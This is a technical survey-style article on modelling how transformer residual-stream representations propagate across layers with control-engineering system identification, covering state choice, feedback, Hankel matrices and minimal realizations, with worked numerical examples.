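# System identification across transformer depth: state-space models of how representations propagate between layers

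## Transformer layers and system identification: the background

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of changing systems from records of their inputs and outputs. Engineers use it on aircraft wings, distillation columns, power amplifiers and heated buildings. A transformer, the type of neural network behind present-day language models, passes its data through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and each layer starts from the result of the one before. If we treat the layer number as time, we can describe the network's internal activity as the path of a system through time and ask how small a model would reproduce what travels from the early layers to the late ones.

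### Inside a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that is often used in this literature, has 4,096. The network then updates each vector layer by layer (GPT-3 has 96 layers, Llama 3.1 8B has 32), and a final matrix converts the last version into a score for every possible next token.

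Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens: for a given token it computes a weight for that token and for each earlier one, and uses these weights to mix information from their vectors. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the entries of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither component replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that one layer amounts to

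x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where x(ℓ) is the token's vector on entering layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of attention and m(ℓ) the output of the MLP. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, write out the exact order of operations for models of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 kind. Attention takes in normalized copies of x(ℓ) for the tokens it looks at. The MLP takes in a normalized copy of x(ℓ) + a(ℓ), so m(ℓ) depends on what attention has just added. Normalization here means dividing a vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescaling each entry by a learned constant, which keeps the components' inputs at a steady size even as the vector itself grows with depth.

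Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe every layer as reading from it and writing to it. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix to get its input, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. All layers share one vector space because vectors in a sum must have the same dimension and use the same coordinates. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus every output so far, and layer 3's contribution remains available at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Because the layers share a space, it also makes sense to subtract the vector at one layer from the vector at the next.

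The coordinates of the residual stream have little meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

### The state-space model

Control engineers describe a system through its state, a set of quantities that, together with the inputs still to come, determines everything that follows. The simplest linear form of a state-space model is a pair of equations:

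x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

In a model of a heated room, for example, k counts five-minute intervals. The input u(k) consists of the external influences on the room, which are the heater's power, the outdoor temperature and the sunshine. The output y(k) is the thermometer reading. The state x(k) holds the temperatures of the indoor air and the walls. The matrix A describes how the current temperatures affect the next ones, B describes how the inputs affect them, and C selects the part of the state that the thermometer measures, here the air temperature.

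Suppose that in five minutes the air closes a tenth of its gap to the walls and gains 0.2 degrees per kilowatt of heating, while the walls close a hundredth of their gap to the air and a hundredth of their gap to the outdoors. If the air is at 20 °C, the walls are at 15 °C, the outdoors is at 0 °C and a 3 kW heater is running, the air temperature five minutes later is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.6 = 20.1 °C, and the wall temperature is 0.01 × 20 + 0.98 × 15 = 14.9 °C. If the walls had started at 19 °C, the air would have reached 20.5 °C. The air temperature alone is therefore not a state, because two rooms with the same air temperature can differ five minutes later, even with the same heating and outdoor temperature.

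The number of state variables is the order of the model, so this room has order two. Patel's IIT Kanpur lecture notes, *Modeling in State Space, Equilibrium, and Linearization*, define the state as the smallest sufficient set of variables. In practice, people often start with a state that is too large and reduce it later, and they nearly always do this with transformers.

State variables have the same freedom of coordinates as the residual stream. For example, one could describe the room by the average of its two temperatures and the difference between them. This would change A, B and C but leave the order and every predicted thermometer reading the same. Part of the appeal of estimating the order is that it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

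### Linear, nonlinear, and the matrices in between

A system is linear if scaling an input scales its effect by the same factor, and the effects of separate inputs add. In a linear model of room temperature, for example, doubling the heater's power doubles its contribution to the temperature, and the sun's contribution is added to the heater's. A transformer layer is nonlinear in at least three places: the attention weights depend on the tokens they multiply, the MLP applies a nonlinear activation function, and normalization divides each vector by a number that depends on that vector.

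A state-space model is time-invariant if its matrices A, B and C stay the same at every step, and time-varying if they change. Every transformer layer has its own weights, so the natural model over depth is a layer-varying linear model, with a different matrix A(ℓ) at each layer.

A nonlinear function can be approximated near a given point by a linear one, using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input at that point. If the input moves by a small amount δ, the output moves by roughly the Jacobian times δ. The Jacobian depends on the point. In Patel's example of a pendulum with friction, the Jacobians at the hanging and upright positions differ only in the sign of a single entry, yet a small push dies away in the first position and grows in the second. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) applies this to transformers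 with the layer Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of x(ℓ+1) with respect to x(ℓ) at the activation that a given text produces. The chain of layer Jacobians along one prompt is a layer-varying linear model, valid only for small departures from that prompt's path.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, often uses only 64 or 128 dimensions internally. A head of that size carries information from one token's stream to another's through a matrix of rank at most 128, even if the stream has 4,096 dimensions.

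The singular value decomposition factors any matrix M into U Σ Vᵀ. Vᵀ rotates or reflects the input, Σ stretches it by different amounts along perpendicular axes, and U rotates or reflects the result. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. Matrices computed from real data rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so in practice the rank depends on the threshold below which values are ignored. Keeping the r largest singular values and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix of rank r in the least-squares sense. Many methods for finding small models consist mainly of applying this truncation to a well-chosen matrix, such as the Hankel matrix, which records how later outputs respond to earlier inputs.

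### Why identify a network whose equations are known?

An engineer can derive the numbers in A, B and C from first principles, starting from the heat capacity of air, the conductivity of the insulation and the area of the windows. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* calls the result a white-box model. System identification instead estimates the numbers from data. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) describes four parts: the data, a set of candidate models, a method for selecting the candidate that fits best, and validation on data that cover the intended use.

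Real projects often mix the two. In *Identifying suitable models for the heat dynamics of buildings*, Bacher and Madsen (2011) took the form of their equations from physics and estimated the parameters from six days of five-minute readings in a 120 m² wooden building in Denmark. The building's electric heaters followed a pseudo-random on-off pattern, designed to excite its heat dynamics on several time scales and to be uncorrelated with the weather. Bacher and Madsen began with one heat capacity for the entire building and tried successively larger models, up to one with five temperatures: the indoor air, the inner walls and furniture, the outer shell, the heaters and the sensor itself. They accepted a larger model only if it fit significantly better by a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level.

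System identification can be useful for a transformer even though the weights already give its complete, exact equations. The equations of Llama 3.1 8B contain about eight billion numbers and give no compact account of what passes from one layer to the next. Linearization does not help much by itself, because a single layer's Jacobian for a single token has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million, and changes with the prompt. Deriving a short description from a long one is a familiar task in control engineering. Ljung even says that identification "is really system approximation", closely related to model reduction, which replaces a large known model with a small one.

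Building engineers have done the same thing with a system they knew in full. *From white-box to grey-box modelling of the heat dynamics of buildings* (2022) runs a detailed simulation of a four-floor building in Spain and fits a simple heat model to the simulated temperatures as if they were measurements, so no sensors are needed.

Unlike thermometer readings, recorded transformer activations have no measurement noise beyond rounding. If a small model has access to all the relevant inputs and still mispredicts however much data it is fitted to, the error is structural, meaning that the true map lies outside the set of candidates. Schoukens and Ljung warn that some standard results of linear identification fail when structural errors outweigh noise, and they advise fitting most closely in the region where the model will be used. Running the network gives the exact answer for any one prompt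 with little computation, so a surrogate, meaning a small model used in place of the network, is useful only if it holds across many prompts or reveals something that is hard to see in the full computation.

### Depth as time

The idea of treating layers as time steps is older than most work on language models. It began with residual networks, which date from 2015 and in which each layer adds its output to its input. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, traces it to papers of 2017 by Weinan E, by Haber and Ruthotto, and by Lu and colleagues. They noticed that the residual update looks like Euler's method for solving a differential equation. If dx/dt = f(x, t), Euler's method approximates the solution in steps of length Δt:

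x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · f(x(t), t)

When Δt = 1, this is a residual layer. In 2018, Chen and colleagues used this observation to build networks with continuous depth. In 2019, Lu and colleagues applied it to transformers, treating tokens as particles that interact through attention.

The differential equation may be a poor approximation of a transformer, because Euler's method is accurate when the steps are small, and nothing in a transformer's design makes them small. According to Farid, whether a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper depends on its initialization and on how its layers are scaled. System identification doesn't require the network to approach one, since it works with discrete steps. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats the forward pass as a sequence of maps, one per layer, and uses the continuous picture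 only to organize the discussion.

Two other differences from an ordinary physical system cause more difficulty. A forward pass has between 6 and about 100 steps, too few for concepts about long-run behaviour to apply, and the rule changes at every step. The Danish building supplied more than 1,700 successive readings, all of which helped to estimate the same A and B. A transformer layer acts only once on each token, so learning more about that layer requires more tokens and more prompts, because the same pass can't be recorded for longer.

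Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, applied the approach to activations measured in a production-scale language model, borrowing from neuroscientists who study populations of neurons as dynamical systems. They ran 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia articles through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's residual stream before each attention and MLP component, which gives 64 states of 4,096 numbers each. Individual coordinates were strongly correlated from one state to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The distance between successive states also grew with depth, most steeply in the last third of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts found the correlation unexpected because the stream has no special coordinates. Part of it is built in, though, because x(ℓ+1) contains x(ℓ) as a term in any coordinates.

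This earlier work mostly described trajectories, although some experiments displaced the stream and followed its path. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes the earlier measures, which quantify how much and how fast representations change, from its own method, which fits an explicit linear operator to the transitions. A state-space model also requires a decision about what counts as state and what counts as input, and the 2026 papers differ on this. Dhor and Chen follow one token and treat the contribution of attention as an external input. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* treats the vectors of all tokens together as the state. For a 500-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, the first choice gives a state of 4,096 numbers and the second about two million.

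## Choosing the state, the inputs and the outputs of a forward pass

Whether a vector counts as a state depends on what we treat as an input. In the heated room, we can predict later temperatures from the air and wall temperatures only if we also know the heating and the weather. Researchers who model forward passes have used three different states, each sufficient when certain other quantities are constant or known. Depending on the choice of state, inputs and outputs, the linearized response of one network to one prompt can have order one or order 4,096.

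### Three choices of state

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, use the last token's vector as the state and keep the other tokens' vectors fixed as context. They first run the prompt normally and store every vector at every layer. Each layer's map then applies the layer to any last-token vector, together with the stored vectors of the other tokens, and returns the last-token vector for the next layer. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, also use only the last token's vector as the state, and add vectors to it to steer the model's behaviour.

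Freezing the context introduces no error when the change starts at the last token. As Farid explains, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the change cannot spread to the other tokens and return. The map still includes the effect of attention, because changing the last token's vector changes how much it draws from each of the others.

The frozen-context state leaves out changes that start at other tokens. If an experimenter alters the vector of a name in the middle of the prompt, the change reaches the last token through attention, but the map has no variable for it. Each prompt also needs its own map, which covers only one next token. Once the model has generated that token, the old last token becomes part of the context. Skifstad and colleagues ignore this link between forward passes when they plan their interventions, then reapply the plan in each new pass.

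Dhor and Chen also follow one token, but they replace the stored context with a record of what attention delivered. The layer update, with attention's output (its "write") as the input u(ℓ), is then

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + u(ℓ) + m(x(ℓ) + u(ℓ)),

where m is the layer's MLP together with its normalization. Together, x(ℓ) and u(ℓ) determine the next vector exactly, and the formula is the same for every prompt and every token position. This lets Dhor and Chen combine tokens from a large body of text when they estimate a layer.

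The model predicts how a token's vector will change from layer to layer if we supply the attention write at every layer, but it does not include the rule that produces those writes. In the real network, a different vector at layer 5 would have led to different writes at layers 6, 7 and 8, and the model does not predict those differences.

The third option is to put the vectors of all tokens into one state, as *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* does. A forward pass then needs no inputs, because the embedded prompt is the initial state and determines all later ones. This state leaves out nothing in the forward pass, but it is very large. With 128 tokens and a width of 4,096, it has 524,288 numbers, and a matrix from one layer's state to the next has about 275 billion entries. Nearly half of them are zero because tokens cannot read later tokens, but the rest still outnumber the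 parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model by about 17 to one. No realistic collection of prompts would determine such a matrix. The size of the state also varies with the length of the prompt, so prompts of 100 and 128 tokens do not share a state space. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* switches off the output of attention from a chosen layer onward, either at every token or at every token except the last, and measures how the predictions change, rather than trying to fit a matrix.

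Some studies use one vector per prompt and no inputs. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* fits a single matrix that maps each layer's vector to the next. Strictly speaking, such a vector is not a state, because two prompts can have the same vector at one layer and then receive different attention writes. The fit treats this difference as error.

Leaving out an input can make a fitted model unstable. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, simulated predator and prey populations under periodic outside forcing. The model they fitted without the forcing as an input was unstable, but when they included it, they recovered the true equations to within machine precision.

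### Inputs and persistent excitation

Data can determine a model only if the inputs vary in enough directions, a requirement known as persistent excitation. If the heater in the room had run at 3 kW all week, its effect on the readings would have been indistinguishable from that of any other constant source of heat. Formally, an input record is persistently exciting of order k if its stretches of k consecutive inputs, each stacked into a single vector, span the space of all such vectors.

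Willems and colleagues proved a classical result, often called the fundamental lemma, about linear systems that are controllable, which means that their inputs can drive the state anywhere. For such a system, one sufficiently exciting record is enough to construct every other trajectory. A forward pass of 32 layers is usually too short for this. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) extends the lemma to several short records that are exciting collectively, even if none is exciting by itself. Running many prompts through one network produces a similar set of short records, but the lemma assumes the same matrices at every step. If each layer has its own matrices, a token supplies just one sample per layer, and the requirement reduces to a rank condition that the combined state and input vectors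 from all the samples at that layer span the joint space of states and inputs.

The easiest way to get variation is to change the prompt, which changes the initial state, but this may not provide enough. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* uses 100 prompts per subject on a model of width 2,048, which gives at most 100 independent directions at any one layer. Combining all 36 layer steps gives 3,600 samples but assumes that every layer has the same matrix, and the fit still keeps only 100 directions.

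Prompt templates can reduce the variation further. Nettasinghe and Joseph put film and product reviews into a template that ends with "Overall, I feel", so before the first layer the last-token vectors differ only in their position embeddings. A regression on those vectors would reveal almost nothing about the first layer. Their method does not need the variation because it computes derivatives around each prompt instead of fitting a matrix across prompts.

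Attention writes vary at every layer, so they supply excitation throughout the pass. To treat them as inputs, Dhor and Chen follow the convention of *Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (2014), a method that estimates A and B together from recorded states and inputs so that the fit does not attribute the inputs' effects to the system. Their theory requires the writes to vary in every direction, and they expect a sufficiently diverse body of text to ensure this. In their data from the 4,096-dimensional Qwen3-8B-Base, however, the variation is very uneven, and the total variance of the writes is only 10.8 times the variance along the strongest direction. This ratio is one definition of effective rank, and it would be 4,096 if all directions varied equally. Dhor and Chen therefore keep only the 64 leading directions of the writes. The excitation condition is much easier to meet within those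 64, and the effects of the writes outside them become part of the error.

An experimenter can also add vectors to the residual stream. Nettasinghe and Joseph add a multiple of one fixed concept vector per layer, so the input at each layer is a single number. The concept vector is the difference between the average activations for two classes of text, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Skifstad and colleagues allow any vector at any layer, which makes B the identity matrix. The experimenter can then excite the network in every direction, but many of these directions may hardly occur in ordinary text. The model therefore describes how the network responds to interference, which may differ from how it handles normal prompts.

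### Attention writes depend on the state

The network computes each attention write from the residual stream, including the vector of the token that receives the write. Control engineers call this feedback, and it complicates identification.

Suppose a thermostat controls the heated room and the wall temperature is constant. Let x be the air temperature's deviation from the target and u the heating's deviation from its usual power. With the numbers used earlier, the room follows x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.2 u(k). If the thermostat adds 2 kW for every degree below the target, then u(k) = −2 x(k), and the recorded temperatures follow x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k). Any coefficients A on x and B on u with A − 2B = 0.5 fit these records perfectly, including the true pair (0.9 and 0.2) and a pair in which the heater has no effect (0.5 and 0).

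Brunton and colleagues point out that when the input is an exact function of the state, no regression can separate their effects. Weaker feedback is also a problem. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that feedback correlates the input with the noise, while the standard algorithms assume the two are uncorrelated. In a transformer, the part of a layer that a linear model fails to capture acts as noise, and it can correlate with the attention writes.

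Dhor and Chen measured the dependence between state and input in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, using text from Wikipedia. Their Koopman method requires a list of features computed from each vector, so they looked for the combination of state features and the combination of input coordinates that correlate most strongly. At the middle layer, this top canonical correlation is 0.82 in GPT-2 small, 0.96 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.95 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A correlation of 0.96 makes the variance of the estimated coefficients for that pair of directions about 13 times what it would be without the correlation. The strong dependence is confined to a few directions, and the state explains only 8%, 22% and 16% of the variance of the writes in the three models.

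Next they removed the part of the writes that the state explains and refitted the model. The eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it scales the directions it does not turn, moved by 6.8, 9.1 and 5.2 times the sampling floor, which is the difference between fits to two separate halves of the data. Sampling error therefore cannot account for the shifts.

Some algebra shows what changed. Write the input as u = Gx + r, where Gx is the part that the state predicts and r is the remainder. Then

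Ax + Bu = (A + BG)x + Br.

A least-squares fit to x and r therefore gives A + BG, while a fit to x and u gives A. In the room with the thermostat, G is −2, and A + BG is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A describes how the state carries over if attention's contribution stays fixed, while A + BG includes attention's usual reaction to the state. Both fits make identical predictions on the data used to estimate them, so comparing their errors cannot show which is right. Dhor and Chen report the fit to the unadjusted writes as their main result and call the choice the "sharpest open modelling question in the framework". Their theorem that A is unique assumes that states and inputs are uncorrelated. The adjusted fit meets this condition by construction, but the main fit does not.

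Engineers deal with feedback by injecting a signal of their own. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) splits the measured input into an unknown feedback part and a known random part that is independent of the noise, then uses the known part as an instrumental variable. Correlating the data with the injected signal instead of the full input removes the bias. Deliberately added vectors can serve the same purpose in a transformer, and the experimenter can also rerun the same pass under identical conditions, which building engineers cannot do. Nettasinghe and Joseph run each test prompt once with a small multiple of the concept vector added and once with it subtracted. Dividing the difference in the output by the difference in the input gives the response without a model of how attention normally behaves.

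### The output affects the order

The output could be the final residual vector, the logits (the scores for every possible next token) or a probe score. The network normalizes the final vector before computing the logits, so doubling that vector leaves them unchanged. A model of the final vector therefore has to reproduce a length that does not affect the logits. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* compares probabilities, and counts the output as unchanged if the divergence between the normal and altered predictions stays below a chosen tolerance. That is a reasonable test of an intervention, but the divergence is not a linear function of the state, so it does not fit the form y = Cx.

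A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. Skifstad and colleagues use a similar score, the component of the vector along a concept direction, at every layer. Nettasinghe and Joseph predict such a score only at the final layer.

When the output is a single final score, a state of order one is enough to predict how small additions around one prompt change it. The change is the sum of each layer's input times a fixed gain, so the state needs to hold only the running total. Nettasinghe and Joseph use 32 state variables because they construct their model forward from layer Jacobians, without knowing the gains in advance. If the input at every layer can be any vector and the output is the complete final residual vector, the state must carry every difference that survives to the end, and the exact order can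 be 4,096 in a network of width 4,096. The order depends on the choice of states, inputs and outputs as well as on the network, so published orders are comparable only if those choices match.

### Layers differ, and vectors grow

Fitting one matrix for all layers would make far better use of scarce data. Dhor and Chen tested how this affects prediction error by comparing one matrix, fitted to pooled transitions from several depths, with separate fits for each layer. The relative error in the table is the size of the prediction error on new data divided by the size of the quantity predicted.

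| Measurement | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error, separate matrix for each layer | 0.263 | 0.326 | 0.244 |
| Relative error, one pooled matrix | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.291 |
| Increase in error from pooling | 65% | 28% | 19% |
| Eigenvalue distance between neighbouring layers, as a multiple of the sampling floor | 3.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| Growth factor of vector length per layer | 1.111 | 1.077 | 1.326 |
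| Largest growing eigenvalue after adding vector length as a feature | 1.137 | 1.107 | 1.291 |

Dhor and Chen report penalties of 39%, 22% and 16% for pooling, but they divide the increase in error by the pooled error. Relative to the separate fits, pooling raises the error by 65%, 28% and 19%. The penalty is smallest in the largest model, but three models from three families are too few to establish a trend with size. The eigenvalues also differ between neighbouring layers by more than sampling error can explain, so a pooled matrix describes an average layer that may not resemble any actual layer.

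Layers differ partly in scale. Across the layers that Dhor and Chen analysed, the typical length of the residual vector grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A pooled least-squares fit to the raw vectors would therefore give more weight to the late layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the same relative error would count about 19 times as much in the last of these layers as in the first.

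The growth also appears in the fitted models. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the vector's length to their features, the largest eigenvalue above one came within 3% of the measured growth factor per layer in all three models. They take this as a sign that the fit captures real dynamics, since nothing in the procedure forces the numbers to match. It is not entirely clear why they match, however, because multiplying every vector's length by 1.111 raises its logarithm by a constant, which by itself corresponds to an eigenvalue of one. The eigenvalue above one probably involves the other features too.

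### Matching the setup to the question

The frozen-context state suits questions about interventions on a particular prompt, such as which layer to intervene at to change the answer most. The inputs are the vectors that the interventions add, and the output is a concept score or the difference between two logits. The results apply only to that prompt, so a general claim requires repeating the analysis on many others.

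Following single tokens, with attention writes as inputs, is a better way to learn what a layer does to ordinary text, because this setup can draw on any number of prompts. Each layer should have its own matrix. The matrix to report is A if the question is what the layer does apart from attention's reaction to the state, and A + BG if the question is how vectors typically evolve as the network runs.

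Studying how information moves between tokens requires the all-token state. For example, an experimenter might ask whether a name early in the prompt can still affect the answer after layer 20. The full matrix is impractical to compute, but the experimenter can change the name's vector at that layer, run the remaining layers and compare the logits. This takes no more computation than an ordinary forward pass.

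## The smallest state that connects earlier layers to later ones

For a given choice of inputs and outputs, a linear model of a forward pass has a smallest possible state, which can have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. A direction in the state is necessary only if earlier inputs can change it and it affects later outputs. Control engineers developed this theory in the 1960s for systems with the same matrices at every step, and later extended it to systems whose matrices change from step to step, as they do across a network's layers.

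### Reachable and observable directions

If the model x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), y(k) = C x(k) starts from a zero state and receives one unit of input, its state becomes B, then AB, then A²B, and so on. Inputs at different times can therefore produce any linear combination of the columns of B, AB, A²B, …, and these combinations are the reachable directions. To test observability, we start from a state x and give no input. The outputs are Cx, CAx, CA²x, …, and if all of them are zero, we can't distinguish x from the zero state by observing the outputs.

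Consider a residual stream with only four coordinates:

A = diag(1, 0.5, 1, 0.8), B = (1, 1, 1, 0), C = (1, 1, 0, 1)

Because A is diagonal, the coordinates don't mix. The input at each layer adds the same number to the first three coordinates, and the readout is the sum of the first, second and fourth. Apart from this input, the first and third coordinates keep their values from layer to layer, while the second is halved at each layer. The third does not enter the readout. The fourth does, but the input does not affect it.

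One unit of input changes the next readout by 2 and the four after it by 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625. The formula is CAᵏB = 1 + 0.5ᵏ, where the 1 comes from the first coordinate and the 0.5ᵏ from the second. The other two coordinates have no effect on these numbers, so nobody could discover them from inputs and outputs. Kalman (1963) proved that the input-output behaviour of any linear system determines only the part that is both reachable and observable.

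The inputs move three of the four coordinates, so recorded activations would suggest a larger state. But the first and third coordinates always move together, which leaves two independent reachable directions. Changing the third entry of A from 1 to 0.9 separates them. The model then has three reachable directions and three observable ones (the first, second and fourth coordinates), but every response stays the same and only two directions connect inputs to outputs.

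### The Hankel matrix and the Ho-Kalman theorem

We can get this count from the Hankel matrix without knowing A, B or C. To build it, we choose a point between two layers, called a cut, and tabulate how each input before the cut affects each readout after it. For the four-coordinate stream, the table begins as follows.

| | Last input before the cut | One layer earlier | Two layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
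| First readout after the cut | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| One layer later | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Two layers later | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.0625 |

The third row is 1.5 times the second row minus 0.5 times the first, so the rank is 2. Adding more rows and columns would not raise the rank, because every later response follows the same rule.

The rank equals the minimal order because past inputs can affect future outputs only through the state at the cut. *Nonparametric Finite Time LTI System Identification* (2019) writes the Hankel matrix H as a product OR. The matrix R, with columns B, AB, A²B, …, maps past inputs to the present state, and O, with rows C, CA, CA², …, maps that state to future outputs. If the state has n variables, the product has rank at most n, so a model needs at least two state variables to produce the table above.

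Kalman and Ho (1966), in *Effective construction of linear state variable models from input/output functions*, supplied the other half of the argument, a procedure that builds a model of exactly this order. It also uses the shifted table H⁺, in which every output comes one step later. If H = OR, then H⁺ = OAR, so any factorization of H reveals a version of A. In the example, the top left corner of H has rows (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.25), and the same corner of H⁺ has rows (1.5, 1.25) and (1.25, 1.125). The simplest factorization takes O = H and R as the identity. Then

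A = H⁻¹H⁺, with rows (0, −0.5) and (1, 1.5),

B is the first column of R, (1, 0), and C is the first row of O, (2, 1.5). This two-variable model reproduces the responses 2, 1.5, 1.25 and all later ones. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, those of the first two coordinates, without the 0.8 or the second 1.

Another factorization would give different matrices for the same behaviour. According to *Identification of linear dynamical systems and machine learning* (2020), a realization is minimal exactly when all its directions are reachable and observable, and any two minimal realizations differ only by a change of basis. The table must be large enough to show the full rank. For a system of order n, *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020) gives a sufficient size of at least n steps each of input and output.

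A network has a limited number of layers, so we can never observe its behaviour over a long run. *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data* (Tether, 1970) addresses this situation by building the smallest model that matches a finite list of responses. Such a model describes the transient, the system's initial reaction to an input. That is enough for a forward pass, which consists entirely of transient behaviour.

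### One Hankel matrix for each cut

Suppose one layer of the four-coordinate stream sets the second coordinate to zero, while all the others still apply A. A unit of input before this layer changes every readout after it by exactly 1, because only its effect on the first coordinate survives. The table linking inputs before the layer to readouts after it contains only ones and has rank 1, although the stream is still four coordinates wide. Later inputs fill the second coordinate again, so the state needs two variables further on, and a single order for the entire network would hide the bottleneck.

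In a layer-varying linear model, the effect of an input at layer j on a readout at a later layer i is

C(i) A(i−1) ⋯ A(j+1) B(j).

We can arrange these effects in one table, with a row for each input and a column for each readout. The table is triangular because an input cannot affect an earlier readout. For each cut, the rectangular block that links the inputs before it to the readouts after it plays the role of the Hankel matrix.

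In *Modeling Computational Networks by Time-Varying Systems*, van der Veen and Dewilde (1993) studied fast matrix arithmetic. They treated multiplication by a triangular matrix as a computation in stages, each of which takes in one number and produces one. They proved that the minimal number of state variables (the intermediate numbers passed from stage to stage) at each cut equals the rank of the block at that cut. In *Time-Varying Systems and Computations*, Dewilde and van der Veen describe the state as what the computation has to remember from its past.

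One example from the literature is the matrix with rows (1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24), (0, 1, 1/3, 1/12), (0, 0, 1, 1/4) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The middle cut selects the last two entries of the first two rows, which form a block with rows (1/6, 1/24) and (1/3, 1/12). The second row of this block is twice the first, so the block has rank 1 and a single intermediate number can replace two stored inputs. If any one entry of the block were different, the stage would need two numbers. In this small case, the method saves only one multiplication, using five instead of six. For a triangular matrix with 10,000 rows and ten state variables per stage, however, the number of multiplications can fall from about 50 million to about 800,000.

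The number of state variables can change from layer to layer. It must be small near the ends of a network if each layer has few inputs and outputs. For example, with one scalar input and one scalar readout per layer, the Hankel matrix at the middle cut of a 32-layer network is about 16 by 16, so its rank cannot exceed 16, however wide the residual stream is. If the only output is a single score at the final layer, every Hankel matrix has rank at most 1, which agrees with the running total described earlier.

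### Eigenvalues depend on the basis at each layer

When one matrix A applies at every step, its eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates. New coordinates z = Tx turn A into TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. A layer-varying model allows a different change of basis T(ℓ) at each layer, which turns A(ℓ) into

T(ℓ+1) A(ℓ) T(ℓ)⁻¹.

When the change of coordinates differs between layers, the matrices on either side no longer cancel, and the eigenvalues can change. In the example, the two coordinates that matter have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. Multiplying the second coordinate at layer ℓ by 2^ℓ makes it stay constant instead of halving, so both eigenvalues become 1. The decay moves into B and C. The input coefficient for this coordinate doubles at every layer and the readout coefficient halves, so every response is still 1 + 0.5ᵏ.

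Changing the state coordinates by T(ℓ) does not affect the Hankel matrix at each cut, because O(ℓ)T(ℓ)⁻¹ times T(ℓ)R(ℓ) equals O(ℓ)R(ℓ). Its rank therefore describes the input-output behaviour, whereas the eigenvalues of a single layer's A(ℓ) also depend on how we match coordinates across that layer. In a minimal model, A(ℓ) may not have eigenvalues, because only square matrices have them and A(ℓ) is 1-by-2 if the state shrinks from two variables to one.

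A transformer's residual stream restricts the choice of coordinates. Each layer copies the vector it received and adds its own output. If the coordinates differed between layers, the copy would become multiplication by T(ℓ+1)T(ℓ)⁻¹. If we require it to remain a plain copy, all layers must share the same T, and the eigenvalues are then well defined. Dhor and Chen prove that their eigenvalues stay the same when the same change of basis is applied to the features before and after a layer.

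Scale also matters because attention and the MLP read normalized copies of the stream, so a component's effect on them depends on its size relative to the length of the vector. In Qwen3-8B-Base, that length grows by a factor of about 1.326 per layer. A direction with an eigenvalue of 1.2 in a linear map between raw vectors is therefore amplifying in absolute terms but decaying in relative terms, since its share of the vector falls by about 10% per layer. Researchers also lose the shared basis when they reduce each layer to its own principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most.

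Even with a fixed basis, the eigenvalues of separate layers don't show what happens across several layers. Suppose one layer moves the second coordinate into the first, doubles it and clears everything else. The next layer moves the first coordinate into the second, doubles it again and also clears everything else. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, but a signal that starts in the second coordinate is four times as large after both layers.

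### Gramians and Hankel singular values

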